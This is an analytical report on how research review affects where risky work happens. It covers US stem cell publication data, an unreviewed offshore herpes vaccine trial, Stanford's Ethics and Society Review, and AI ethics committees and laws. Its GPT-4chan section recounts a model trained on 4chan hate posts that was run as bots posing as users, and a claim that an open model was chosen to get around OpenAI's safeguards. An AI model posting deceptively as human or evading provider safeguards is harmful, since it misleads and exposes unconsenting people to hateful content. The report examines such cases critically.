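The studies give different weight to the early years. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery. Almost all the papers in their total came later, when Furman and colleagues also saw a recovery. The total would hardly have changed even if American laboratories had published nothing in 2002 and 2003.

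The studies also counted different kinds of papers. Furman and colleagues included any paper that cited one of the 16 key papers, even if the research didn't use human embryonic cells. Moon and Cho report that Löser and colleagues suggested American performance appears to decline when researchers count papers that cite Thomson's discovery, but holds up when they count only papers on research that derived or used the cells.

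The estimated change in American output also depends on the comparison field, and it varied widely when Furman and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other groups of papers.

| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Other papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

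Furman and colleagues distrust the last comparison because a scientist could easily switch from human embryonic cells to animal or adult ones. But if many Americans had switched, American output in the comparison group would have risen, making the estimated loss larger. The small estimate suggests that Americans lost ground in stem cell research generally. The dispute over embryos may have discouraged the whole field, or other countries may have invested in stem cells for their own reasons. In the second case, the comparison with RNA interference overstates the policy's effect.

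Vakili and colleagues' method may understate the loss because it uses national shares, which must add up to 100%. Several countries restricted this research by law, and when their scientists published less, this raised every other country's share, including that of the US. To avoid this problem, the last two rows of the table below compare each group's output with that of the countries Vakili and colleagues classed as flexible, using their rounded percentages.

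| | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of papers | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries' share | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries' share | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| US papers per 100 from flexible countries | 63 | 67 | 92 |
| Constrained countries' papers per 100 from flexible countries | 20 | 65 | 68 |

By this measure, American output was about 7% lower than expected when compared with other stem cell research, and about 31% lower when compared with RNA interference. The second figure is close to Furman and colleagues' estimate for 2004 to 2007. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which field embryonic stem cell research would have resembled without the policy. Both studies are compatible with a serious loss for about three years. By the end of the decade, the loss was between negligible and moderate.

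### Donors, states and foreign partners

Furman and colleagues estimate, mainly from public pledges, that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001. This was not very hard, because the federal government spent only about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Donors could not have replaced public funding as easily in a field that cost billions.

Some states also paid for the research. New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005. Vakili and colleagues put state funding at $250 million in 2007, though Furman and colleagues report that only a limited fraction of the money states had approved had reached researchers by then. Until about 2007, publications followed similar trends in states with and without funding. They then rose steeply in the five states that had started paying in 2005 or 2006 and declined in states that never paid.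 California produced 30% of American publications and Massachusetts 12%. Both already had strong biology research, but this would not explain why the trends diverged around 2007. State money probably sustained the national recovery but cannot have started it, because American output began to recover in 2004, before the first state grants.

Much of this shift involved researchers changing funders while staying in the same setting. For example, a Harvard biologist who replaced a federal grant with a donation still worked at Harvard and answered to it.

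Collaboration abroad could have moved research out of the United States. From 2002 to 2010, American scientists publishing on human embryonic stem cells had partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two unrestricted fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that these partnerships were a hedge against restrictions at home. But the flexible countries also had far more potential partners. They published 4.9 times as many papers on these cells as the constrained countries, and about 1.5 times as many in the other two fields. Americans who ignored foreign laws when choosing partners would have produced much the same pattern.

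Moon and Cho looked for a more specific effect by separating papers on deriving new cell lines from papers on other topics. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–2005, then rose to 27.3% in 2006–2008. About 70% of American derivation papers had foreign co-authors, compared with 37% of American papers on how the cells turn into specialized tissue. Moon and Cho conclude that American scientists used foreign partners to continue work that the policy discouraged.

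This conclusion rests on very few papers. Americans published two derivation papers in the first period and five in the second, and both of the early ones already had foreign co-authors. Across all topics, ten of the 14 American papers from 1998 to 2001 had foreign co-authors, a higher proportion than in either later period. Congress had already cut off federal money for derivation in 1995, so the 2001 policy could discourage it only indirectly, by preventing scientists who depended on federal grants from using the new lines.

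Vakili and colleagues cite interviews by Dominique McMahon with people in China, India and Brazil who thought that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field. If a Chinese laboratory starts a project for that reason, the project may replace an American one even though nobody has moved, and a study that followed only American projects would miss it.

### Limits on funding and limits in law

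Scientists had much more trouble getting around legal restrictions than funding limits. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as constrained, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, published 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 27% to 28% of other stem cell papers, depending on the period. Relative to the flexible countries, they published about 70% fewer human embryonic stem cell papers than expected from their output in either unrestricted field. The equivalent American shortfall was 7% to 31%.

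Germany had a rule similar to Bush's. German law banned the production of new lines but let scientists import and use lines made before a cutoff date, which was first January 1, 2002, and later May 1, 2007, according to *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*. American scientists could get around Bush's funding limit by finding a private donor, but German scientists could not get around the ban this way. Germany published 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, half its share of other stem cell research. Moon and Cho found that German scientists still contributed to papers on new lines by working with foreign teams.

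Britain allowed scientists to derive new lines under strict licensing by a national authority. British scientists still published 8% of the papers, second only to the Americans and above their 6% share in the other two fields. Strict oversight evidently did not drive this research out of Britain, perhaps because the authority was willing to approve it.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the law. A country that bans this research probably also has fewer scientists who want to do it and fewer officials willing to fund it. Researchers also disagree about which countries were restrictive. Furman and colleagues list Japan among the more permissive countries, as do Moon and Cho. But even with Japan removed, the constrained countries published 7% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells and 19% of those on other stem cells.

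### What publication counts miss

A project that continues in secret at a company looks abandoned in a count of papers. Moon and Cho report Levine's argument that American output fell partly because scientists had moved to the private sector, where they had less reason to publish. If so, some of the loss that Furman and colleagues measured was displacement, and the leakage rate was higher than the published record suggests. Companies published some of their work, and Geron was among the leading American sources of papers that built on the 16 key ones. How much they left unpublished is unknown. Vakili and colleagues did not study patents or drug development, which might have revealed some of it.

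NIH invited proposals in 2000 and then put them on hold. Papers alone are not enough to establish what happened to those proposals, but an investigator could trace them, as with the suspended pathogen projects, because NIH knows who submitted them.

Publication counts also do not measure the harm that opponents wanted to prevent, which was the destruction of embryos. One paper may describe a dozen new cell lines, each from a different embryo, while a hundred others use a single existing line and destroy no embryos. To learn whether the policy saved embryos or only kept the government from paying for their destruction, researchers would need to count the new lines that laboratories derived with private money or abroad, and estimate how many they would have derived without the policy.

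## Experiments by people outside any institution

American scientists who replaced federal stem cell grants with donations mostly stayed at universities that were responsible for their work. William Halford also held a post at Southern Illinois University, but in 2016 he tested a herpes vaccine on 20 people through a private company, without review by the FDA or any ethics board. He said that slow regulators had left him no choice. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, let a language model trained on hateful posts write on a public forum. He was working outside any institution, and his project was never subject to review.

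### The herpes vaccine trial on St. Kitts

Genital herpes can cause recurring, painful sores, and it has no cure. Most of the recent experimental vaccines contained pieces of the virus. Halford, a microbiologist, thought a live virus would work much better, and he had weakened one by cutting out part of a gene that helps it spread, according to BioWorld's *Antigenic breadth key to herpes efforts*. This approach is dangerous because a weakened virus sometimes regains the ability to cause disease.

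In 2015 Halford founded Rational Vaccines with Agustín Fernández, a film producer, and the company licensed two patents from SIU. The founders raised about $700,000 for a trial on the Caribbean island of St. Kitts. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* reports that 20 Americans and Britons with herpes flew there between April and August 2016 for a course of three injections, which he gave in a house. The company offered some of them their travel costs and $500 for finishing the course. The consent forms acknowledged that he was flouting FDA regulations.

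Rational Vaccines (2017) maintained that participants had received the full plan in advance, along with clear procedures for reporting side effects. But a web developer in the trial told KFF Health News that ringing in his ears and slurred speech had persisted since his first dose, and that Halford had blamed a cold. A woman from Colorado told KFF that she had numbness followed by a 30-day outbreak, and that Halford removed her from the trial when she came back for her third injection. The consent form promised a year of follow-up, but Halford stopped sending questionnaires to two people who said he had dropped them. Nobody can now establish whether the vaccine caused these symptoms, partly because no independent observer recorded them at the time.

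Halford had also experimented on people in Illinois. According to KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S*, he injected at least eight patients without written consent in 2013, in hotel rooms a 15-minute drive from his laboratory. He emailed one of them that it would be "suicide" to be too public about his methods. Halford had made the vaccine from the genital type of herpes, but one patient had the type that usually affects the face. After the second injection, that patient developed a rash and a blister, and experts who looked at his medical details thought the vaccine might have given him a second type of herpes. A competent review board would probably have asked about this risk before anyone received a dose.

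### What the results were worth

Seventeen people completed the trial, and all of them said the vaccine had worked better than antiviral drugs. On average, they reported 3.2 times fewer days with symptoms each month. But everyone received the vaccine, so the only comparison was with participants' memories of their years on antivirals. They had flown to the Caribbean hoping for a cure, and people tend to volunteer when their illness is at its worst, after which it often eases anyway.

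The figure of 17 also leaves out three people who did not finish. Two of them later sued the company, together with a man Halford had injected in Illinois, and all three plaintiffs said they had developed lasting complications. Fernández told Illinois Times that the two from St. Kitts had not completed their injections. The unanimous verdict on the vaccine therefore excluded two people who believed it had injured them.

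The journal *Future Virology* rejected Halford's paper in December 2016. One reviewer wrote that "neither safety nor efficacy has been demonstrated by the data presented". The vaccine may still have helped some people. Richard Mancuso, who took part in the trial on St. Kitts, said his outbreaks fell from at least 25 a year to three or four. Reviewed early trials often lack a control group too, but they produce independent records of injuries and use a product of known origin. Halford told his partner only that he had made the vaccine outside the United States.

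The company later repeated some of his animal studies and planned new human trials in Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The earlier participants had taken a real risk, and the vaccine was hardly any closer to approval as a result.

### What the university and the authorities did

SIU had promoted Halford's vaccine research on its website. When reporters asked about the trial in 2017, a spokeswoman said the university was not involved but was confident he had followed appropriate safety protocols. Young (2017), in *Bypassing an IRB Review, Researchers Held Herpes Vaccine Trial on an Island*, pointed out that SIU's IRB policies covered faculty research on people. The university had also promised HHS that it would follow federal standards in all its human research. After HHS demanded an explanation, the IRB found "serious noncompliance" with regulations and university policy.

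Halford, the person most responsible, could not be punished because he had died of cancer in June 2017, two months before the first news reports. The FDA said it had no jurisdiction over foreign trials that don't seek its approval, but it did have jurisdiction over injections given in the United States. Its criminal division opened an investigation, which KFF Health News called unusual in *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research*. When Illinois Times reviewed the case five years after Halford's death, no charges had followed and the participants' lawsuit was still pending. The government of St. Kitts and Nevis, which said nobody had told it about the trial, had also announced an investigation, but no findings had emerged.

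In September 2022, the federal Office for Human Research Protections told SIU that it would not impose sanctions. The university had argued that Halford acted secretly and outside the scope of his job. The office did not entirely agree, but thought it would be hard to prove SIU responsible for the Illinois injections. At the office's request, SIU set up a confidential hotline and expanded its ethics training, though its attorney warned that it might be impossible to stop someone from doing the same thing again if he hid his actions as Halford had.

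### Whether review drove Halford away

Halford told BioWorld that he had talked to NIH and the FDA for ten years and knew they were "not budging". In a statement that Bloom published in *Herpes Vaccine Update*, he said he wanted to offer the vaccine outside the FDA's jurisdiction. He also argued that regulators should weigh the risks of a small trial against the harm of having no effective vaccine. FEE's *Herpes Cure Needs Free To Choose Medicine* (2017), an admiring article from a free-market group, quotes him complaining that officials face no liability for infections that occur while they withhold approval. This is a fair criticism of the incentives in drug regulation, whatever one thinks of how he acted on it.

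But his complaints were about several obstacles. NIH had declined to fund his approach, which was a decision about how to spend research money, not a safety review. He described conversations with the FDA, but not a rejected application. As for ethics boards, KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules* reported that he had failed to secure an IRB, while SIU told Young that he had never brought the trial to its board. Fernández gave another explanation in proto.life's *Peter Thiel's Investment in a Vaccine Company* (2017), saying that Halford thought an IRB was unnecessary, partly because the participants already had herpes.

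The timing suggests that his illness made further delay intolerable to him. By his own account he had been arguing with the agencies since about 2006, but he began injecting himself and others only after doctors diagnosed his cancer in February 2011. In the rejected paper, he wrote that he was unlikely to live long enough to bring a vaccine to trials "by the traditional route".

If Halford is taken at his word, this still counts as displacement, because he expected the normal process to be too slow. But his case is weak evidence that a less burdensome ethics board would have kept him in that process. Brenda Curtis, an IRB member at the University of Pennsylvania, told Young that boards can approve well-prepared plans quickly, and that protecting people is worth an extra month or two. Halford was trying to save years, and much of that time would have gone into the safety testing itself. The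 hotel injections also show that he could avoid review without going to a foreign island. His work was almost certainly riskier than a reviewed trial of the same vaccine, because there was no independent check on the manufacturing, doses or follow-up.

### GPT-4chan

Kilcher's experiment cost far less and put nobody in physical danger. He took GPT-J, a language model that anyone could download, and trained it further on 3.3 million discussion threads from "Politically Incorrect", a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. He called the new model GPT-4chan. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports that he ran nine bots, which posted about 15,000 messages in 24 hours, more than a tenth of everything on the board that day. They posted over 30,000 in all. Users grew suspicious because there were so many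 posts and some were empty. Fortune (2022) explains that the empty posts appeared because the model was imitating people who had posted only a picture, and the bots could not post pictures.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical imaging researcher in Adelaide, wrote that Kilcher's experiment would never pass a human research ethics board. Kilcher had exposed people, probably including many teenagers, to hateful messages without telling them or asking for their consent. Two Stanford professors, Liang and Reich (2022), circulated a statement condemning the experiment, which 360 people had signed by early July. Liang and Reich accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but saw no justification for posting the model's output deceptively.

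Kilcher told Vice that he was not an academic and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He said his critics could not name one instance of harm, and that nobody on such a board would be hurt by more of what they already read there. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, replied that people should not have to wait for a foreseeable harm to occur before objecting to it. Kilcher is probably right that the bots changed little on that board, although nobody measured their effect.

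The project did have some scientific content, though Kilcher could have produced it without posting on 4chan. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of how truthfully models answer questions. Vee argued in *Automated Trolling* (2022) that this was a legitimate contribution, because a test that favors such a model must be flawed. Andrey Kurenkov, then a Stanford doctoral student, offered a more mundane explanation in The Gradient (2022). The multiple-choice questions are built around popular misconceptions, so all these models did worse than random guessing, and a model that had lost some of the misconceptions would score closer to chance.

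Oakden-Rayner's judgment is persuasive about the posting. An American IRB could have refused those few days of posting, but it would have had much less say over the rest of the project, because public data is exempt and IRBs are barred from weighing long-range effects. It would have had no say over the release of the model, which let anyone who downloaded it generate similar messages elsewhere.

### Whether GPT-4chan was displacement

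Kilcher's project was part of the field's risk that review never covered. No university had refused or delayed it, so it does not count as a project driven out by strict review and adds nothing to the leakage rate. Neither looser nor stricter university rules would have changed whether it was supervised.

Kurenkov read the messages on Kilcher's public chat server and found that the original plan included a paper on whether forum users could tell the bots from people. Kilcher later dropped the paper. He may have done so because a journal or conference would have asked about ethics approval, though nothing in Kurenkov's account indicates this. If that was the reason, publication rules turned a piece of research into entertainment without preventing the experiment.

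Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, argued that Kilcher had used GPT-J because OpenAI's safeguards ruled out GPT-3 for such a project. If so, OpenAI's restrictions moved the work to a model whose use nobody oversaw, much as a strict ethics board might push research into an unreviewed setting. But Kilcher also wanted others to be able to reproduce his results, and he could give them a copy of a model built on GPT-J.

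### Researchers who want an ethics board

Some people who work without ethics review find its absence a handicap. Three of the 17 people interviewed by Bo and colleagues reported this problem: a non-profit manager who paid for student fellowships at universities, a researcher at a non-profit in Asia, and a researcher at a North American company. They were the only interviewees who worked outside academia. Three people are very few, and those who volunteered for an interview were probably more interested than most in studying people. None of the 17 worked alone, so the interviews don't show whether unaffiliated researchers have the same difficulty.

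The manager valued universities for their neutrality as well as their ethical oversight. Another interviewee thought companies that do risky research, or want their work to be rigorous, should behave more like academics. More than a decade after Facebook's emotion experiment, two interviewees cited it as an ethical failure. A reputation for careless research can evidently last a long time, so an organization has some reason to want outside approval even when no law requires it.

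This evidence is about research with human participants. A study of how people interact with AI can be expensive no matter who reviews it. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost an estimated $300,000, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at less than $1,000. Lacking an IRB would not hinder a researcher who trains a model to attack software, because that work doesn't require human participants.

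### How others can make unreviewed work costly

Journals can refuse to publish experiments that had no ethics review. Reviewers at *Future Virology* objected to the absence of an IRB in Halford's case, although the thin data would probably have led to rejection anyway. Other scientists still heard the results, because Halford's former doctoral adviser, Daniel Carr, presented them at a meeting of herpes experts in Colorado in 2017. A journal's refusal matters even less to someone like Kilcher, whose video had 143,000 views within about ten days.

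Investors have more influence over a company that needs money for its next trial. After the unreviewed St. Kitts trial, firms connected with Peter Thiel and other backers put $7 million into Rational Vaccines. Fernández said they required the company to "professionalize the science" and seek FDA approval, which requires trials approved by an IRB or a foreign equivalent. Three years after Halford's death, Bloom reported in *Rational Vaccines Continues to Battle Herpes, This Time According to the Playbook* that the company was developing its vaccines by the rules. But the backers had invested after the company advertised the St. Kitts trial as a success. Fernández said the controversy sometimes made fundraising difficult, yet the company eventually raised $42 million. Investors may therefore have rewarded the apparent result more than they penalized the way Halford obtained it.

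Insurance can be another obstacle. An insurer may refuse to cover a clinical trial without ethics approval, and a university's policy may not protect an employee who acts outside his job, as SIU said Halford had. The researcher or the company would then have to pay any compensation. That risk is less of a deterrent to a small company with few assets, and even less of one to a dying researcher. Whether Rational Vaccines had insurance for the trial does not appear to be public.

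The company that hosts an AI model's files can intervene. Before Kilcher published GPT-4chan on Hugging Face, he contacted the company, whose feature for restricting access was not yet ready. Hugging Face at first kept the model available but disabled the tool that let visitors try it on the page. In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the site, chief executive Clément Delangue called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought researchers could learn from the model. After critics pointed out that people were still downloading it, the company hurriedly introduced the access feature, then blocked downloads altogether. By the time the company acted, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

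Nearly all these penalties come after the experiment, when the participants have had their injections or read the messages. They can still deter a researcher who expects to need a journal, an investor or a regulator later, but Halford did not expect to live long and meant to sell his vaccine in countries outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

### What cheap open models change

Halford needed help from other people, any of whom could refuse. Terri Warren, a nurse practitioner who had worked with him on an IRB-approved study, turned him down when he asked her to join the St. Kitts trial. He also needed money, a licensed patent and patients willing to fly to the island.

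Kilcher spent about three months on GPT-4chan. The model he started from was free, and so was the collection of 4chan posts, which academics had published for research. Vee argues that open models, data and courses have ended formal institutions' monopoly on AI research. These resources also remove many of the points at which someone else could object to a project. Kilcher had no grant to lose, no participants to recruit, and no need for an editor to reach an audience.

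Websites can still act against bots that post on them. Kilcher said that 4chan had blocked him, and Reddit hid the posts of many of the Zurich team's accounts before anyone disclosed that experiment. This protection works regardless of who built the model or whether a university employs the researcher, but only when an experiment reaches a website that is looking for bots. If someone trains a downloaded model to exploit software flaws and tests it on a home computer, no website, host or journal has reason to notice until that person publishes the model or uses it.

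## What review AI research meets today in universities and companies

Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan only after more than a thousand people had downloaded it. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) tries to influence AI projects earlier, before researchers receive their funding. It considers harms to society, which IRBs are not supposed to weigh. A researcher who left Stanford for a company might be subject to an internal ethics committee and, if the company trained the largest models, a state safety law. Neither would require her to get an experiment approved by anyone independent of her employer.

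### How Stanford's review works

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) funds research across the university. Since 2020, it has released grants only after applicants complete the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, tied it to grants because researchers who didn't need IRB approval often still needed funding.

Applicants send a statement of about a page with their proposal. They describe the risks their work poses to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will reduce them. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began to ask for specific countermeasures. HAI judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors read each one, usually one who knows the field and one from a different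 discipline, such as philosophy or sociology. They score their level of concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but applicants see only the comments.

The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some at once and asks the teams behind the others to respond, sometimes more than once. This exchange takes one to two weeks, according to the program's website (Stanford University, *Ethics & Society Review*). The panel finally makes a recommendation, but HAI decides whether to fund the project.

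In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from ten of the 35 seeking small ones. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several. This report does not count the process as strict review, because it takes a week or two and refused nobody that year.

### What the first researchers changed

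One team planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would become an excuse to replace teachers, and whether software meant to keep students engaged would focus on those unlikely to drop out anyway. The researchers agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the system on diverse groups.

Another team wanted to develop a noninvasive way to sense stress at work, which employers could use to monitor their staff. Its first response explained how the researchers would protect their own data, but not what would happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel accepted the team's promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but they would do little to stop employers from using the technology to monitor staff.

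Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, as did 67% of those the panel had asked to respond during the review. All were willing to submit a project again, though 37% of those who had passed without a second round would do so only if they had to.

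The 58% is imprecise because the sample is small, and Stanford gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Researchers on the 12 projects that did not answer may have liked the process less, and a few researchers said they had applied to HAI partly because of the review. A dean who supervised some of the people surveyed co-wrote the paper. The dean did not analyze the raw answers, but respondents may still have been reluctant to complain.

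Influencing a project's design also does not necessarily reduce its risk. In follow-up interviews covering 15 projects, only four people could name a specific part of their research that had changed. One had reorganized the whole project around privacy. Six more, whose work had barely begun, expected changes later.

The interviewees' answers about time were the most informative about displacement. Nearly all of them said time constraints would keep them from taking part if the process became more burdensome. They were talking about one grant program, not about leaving Stanford. But they had liked the review, and researchers who resented it would presumably give up sooner.

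The survey respondents generally agreed that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal. The interviewees who doubted this were mainly engineers. One argued that ethical concerns about where research might lead made it more important to study the question, since somebody would do so anyway. Engineers would probably run many of the experiments that a stricter committee refused, and they are the people companies most want to hire.

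### What has happened at Stanford since

The review has lasted and grown. In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds. Bias was the most common risk, identified in 80% of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse at 61%. In one case, researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realized while writing their statement that someone could use the same tool to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, but the panel wanted more. After consulting officials and companies, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

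This is the best evidence that the process can deal with dangerous capabilities as well as unfair algorithms, but it depended on researchers willing to look for problems in their own work. If a team's countermeasures do not adequately address the risk, the ESR explains its objection to the team and informs the funder. The letter does not include a count of such cases.

The requirement still applied to the grants HAI offered in August 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* announced about 25 awards of up to $75,000 each and listed the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria. In the previous round, 272 teams competed and 29 won, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026). The panel sees only the proposals HAI wants to fund, so the other 243 teams could seek funding elsewhere without any panelist having read their plans.

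A team that the panel opposed could do the same. Bernstein and colleagues deny that the ESR threatens academic freedom, because researchers "are still free to pursue their research through other funding sources". That is a reasonable defense of a small program, but it also means that researchers can avoid the review by using other funding. A professor with a company grant could do so without leaving the university. As more funders adopt the ESR, it becomes harder to avoid and this defense gets weaker. The Stanford Daily reported that the ESR had begun to expand beyond HAI, and Stanford University (2023) said that several major technology companies, which it did not name, were using it as a model.

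### What ordinary ethics committees miss

Most universities have nothing like the ESR and rely on the committees that protect research participants. In *Looking before we leap* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined how these committees handle AI research in universities and companies. It worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to hold workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions and to interview eight experts.

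Like American IRBs, these committees have traditionally considered harm to participants but not to society. The institute gives examples of controversial work that passed institutional review, including image recognition software that supposedly identified gay people or criminals.

Committee members are often unpaid volunteers with little training in AI. They usually review a project once, before it starts, although an AI project can change a great deal later. When a university works with a company, several committees may review the same project by different standards, which delays it. For high-risk AI research, the institute recommended further reviews at later stages, such as before publication. The participants in the institute's study were already interested in research ethics, so the study is better evidence of which problems can occur than of how common they are.

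Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024) were more optimistic in *Ethical AI governance*, concluding from AI-related ethics applications at a single institution that existing committees could support the consideration of ethical issues in AI research. But a study of applications can cover only projects that researchers submitted, so it would miss a project that trained a model to attack software if nobody had to apply first.

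### Current proposals for universities

The University of Oxford is revising its ethics review for AI. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, describe a March 2024 workshop there for committee members and researchers from medicine, computer science, law and other fields. They recommended criteria for separating high-risk from low-risk AI research, a specialist panel to advise committees, a register of AI studies and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change. Oxford has begun setting up the panel and the register.

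These changes would make review better informed and, for some projects, more demanding. Participants also worried about committees making the opposite mistake and treating every AI project as high-risk because the technology is new. They discussed research that deliberately develops "bad" AI to train "good" AI, and thought committees should judge such work by its purpose and the type of AI involved. Kerasidou and colleagues warn of unnecessary scrutiny and delay, but they do not discuss whether researchers would respond by taking their work elsewhere. The register could help answer that question if Oxford uses it to record which AI studies its committees delay or refuse, because someone could then ask the researchers what they did next.

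In the United States, *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues) proposes a three-stage framework for reviewing AI studies. As the title indicates, the framework concerns research with human subjects and is meant to make review more efficient. It would not bring the hacking experiment before a committee.

Congress ordered something closer to a national version of the ESR. A provision in U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* gave NSF until August 2024 to start requiring applicants to address the foreseeable risks of their research to society, where relevant, and considering their answers when it awards grants. NSF was still asking the public for advice after that deadline, so Stanford wrote to it in November 2024. In July 2026, NSF proposed to rewrite its entire grant guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarizes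 some of the main changes, such as those to research security and the termination of grants, but a statement of social risks is not among them.

Such a rule would be harder to avoid than Stanford's, because it would still apply to an applicant who moved to another university. But it would be easy to satisfy, because the law lets applicants assert that no foreseeable risks are apparent. Like NIH's genetic engineering guidelines, it also would not bind anyone who could do without the agency's money.

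None of these proposals would have a committee approve every hazardous AI experiment at a university, and they contain little about displacement. One exception, reported by Knight and colleagues, is the sociologist Christine Hine's recommendation that universities check how they distinguish research from consultancy, so that academics cannot avoid ethics review by calling a project consulting. This kind of move would be very hard to see from outside, since a professor might do the same experiment in the same laboratory under a different contract.

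### Ethics committees inside companies

Some companies review research even though no law requires it. According to McKee (2023), who works at Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research established its Ethics Review Program in 2013 and Google DeepMind established its Institutional Review Committee in 2019 (*Human Participants in AI Research*). Bernstein and colleagues credit Microsoft's program with considering effects on communities and societies as well as individuals, and drew on it when they designed the ESR. In this respect, an academic who moved to Microsoft might face a broader review than at her university.

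Company reviewers find it hard to be independent. McKee recommends that reviewers have no part in the research and no conflicting interest in its results, such as a financial one. A company's employees will struggle to meet the second condition if the research could lead to a successful product. University committees also judge their colleagues' work, and don't always do it well, but American IRBs must follow federal rules, whereas a company can write its own rules, overrule its committee or abolish it. Meta's internal panel has the same weakness.

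The Ada Lovelace Institute found that corporate committees tended to have more resources than academic ones, but that many kept their procedures and decisions secret to protect intellectual property. When they consulted outside experts, they used strict nondisclosure agreements. This made some of the companies' research partners suspicious. As an example of unethical research that a company had approved, the institute cites a Google paper that it believes contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighur population.

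Outsiders can't tell whether these committees are lenient, because the committees work in secret. A company's committee might refuse dangerous experiments more often than any university does, since the company has more to lose from a scandal, or it might approve everything.

### Rules that apply only to published research

Conferences and journals have their own ethics requirements, which apply to both company and academic authors. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) examined the rules at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and at the publisher Springer. In 2020, NeurIPS asked authors to write about the broader impacts of their work. A year later, it replaced this with a checklist covering workers' pay and links to IRB approvals "if applicable". ICLR introduced a code of ethics in 2021, under which authors should assess and report whether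 a study with human subjects or annotators needs approval. Springer asks authors to state that a committee approved or exempted the study.

To check whether authors complied, Hawkins and Mittelstadt looked for papers that had collected new data from online workers, who might label images or rate a chatbot's answers. NeurIPS published 143 such papers from 2018 to 2021.

| NeurIPS papers using online workers | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
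|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 24 | 37 | 34 | 48 |
| Mentioned ethics review | 0% | 0% | 18% | 19% |
| Disclosed payment | 4% | 11% | 12% | 54% |

The checklist evidently made authors disclose what they paid, but it barely changed how many mentioned ethics review, perhaps because many had not sought review and could reasonably decide the question did not apply to them. Researchers disagree about whether people who label data are human subjects.

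McKee found higher rates using a broader definition. He had a language model read every paper at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2022 and at AAAI, another large conference, from 2021 to 2023. About 9% had collected original data from people. Of these, 26% reported independent ethics review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI). The gap between the two conferences suggests that a venue's rules and habits matter. Both studies count only reported reviews, so they probably understate how much review took place.

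The simplest way for a company to avoid these requirements is not to publish. AI researchers who join companies already publish much less, for reasons unrelated to ethics checklists. When they do publish, editors see the work only after the experiment is over. A link to an IRB approval is also irrelevant to a study that involves only software.

### What three states require of frontier developers

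California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and these laws apply whether or not a company publishes its research. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main provisions. All three laws rely on safety frameworks, in which a company explains how it will assess and limit the most serious dangers from its models.

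| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Safety framework | Must be public | Must be public | Similar |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar duty |
| Notable addition | Protection for whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

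The laws are aimed at a handful of companies. New York's main duties apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A professor who left a university for OpenAI would therefore join a company that had to publish its framework, but a start-up the professor founded to do the same experiments would not have to publish one.

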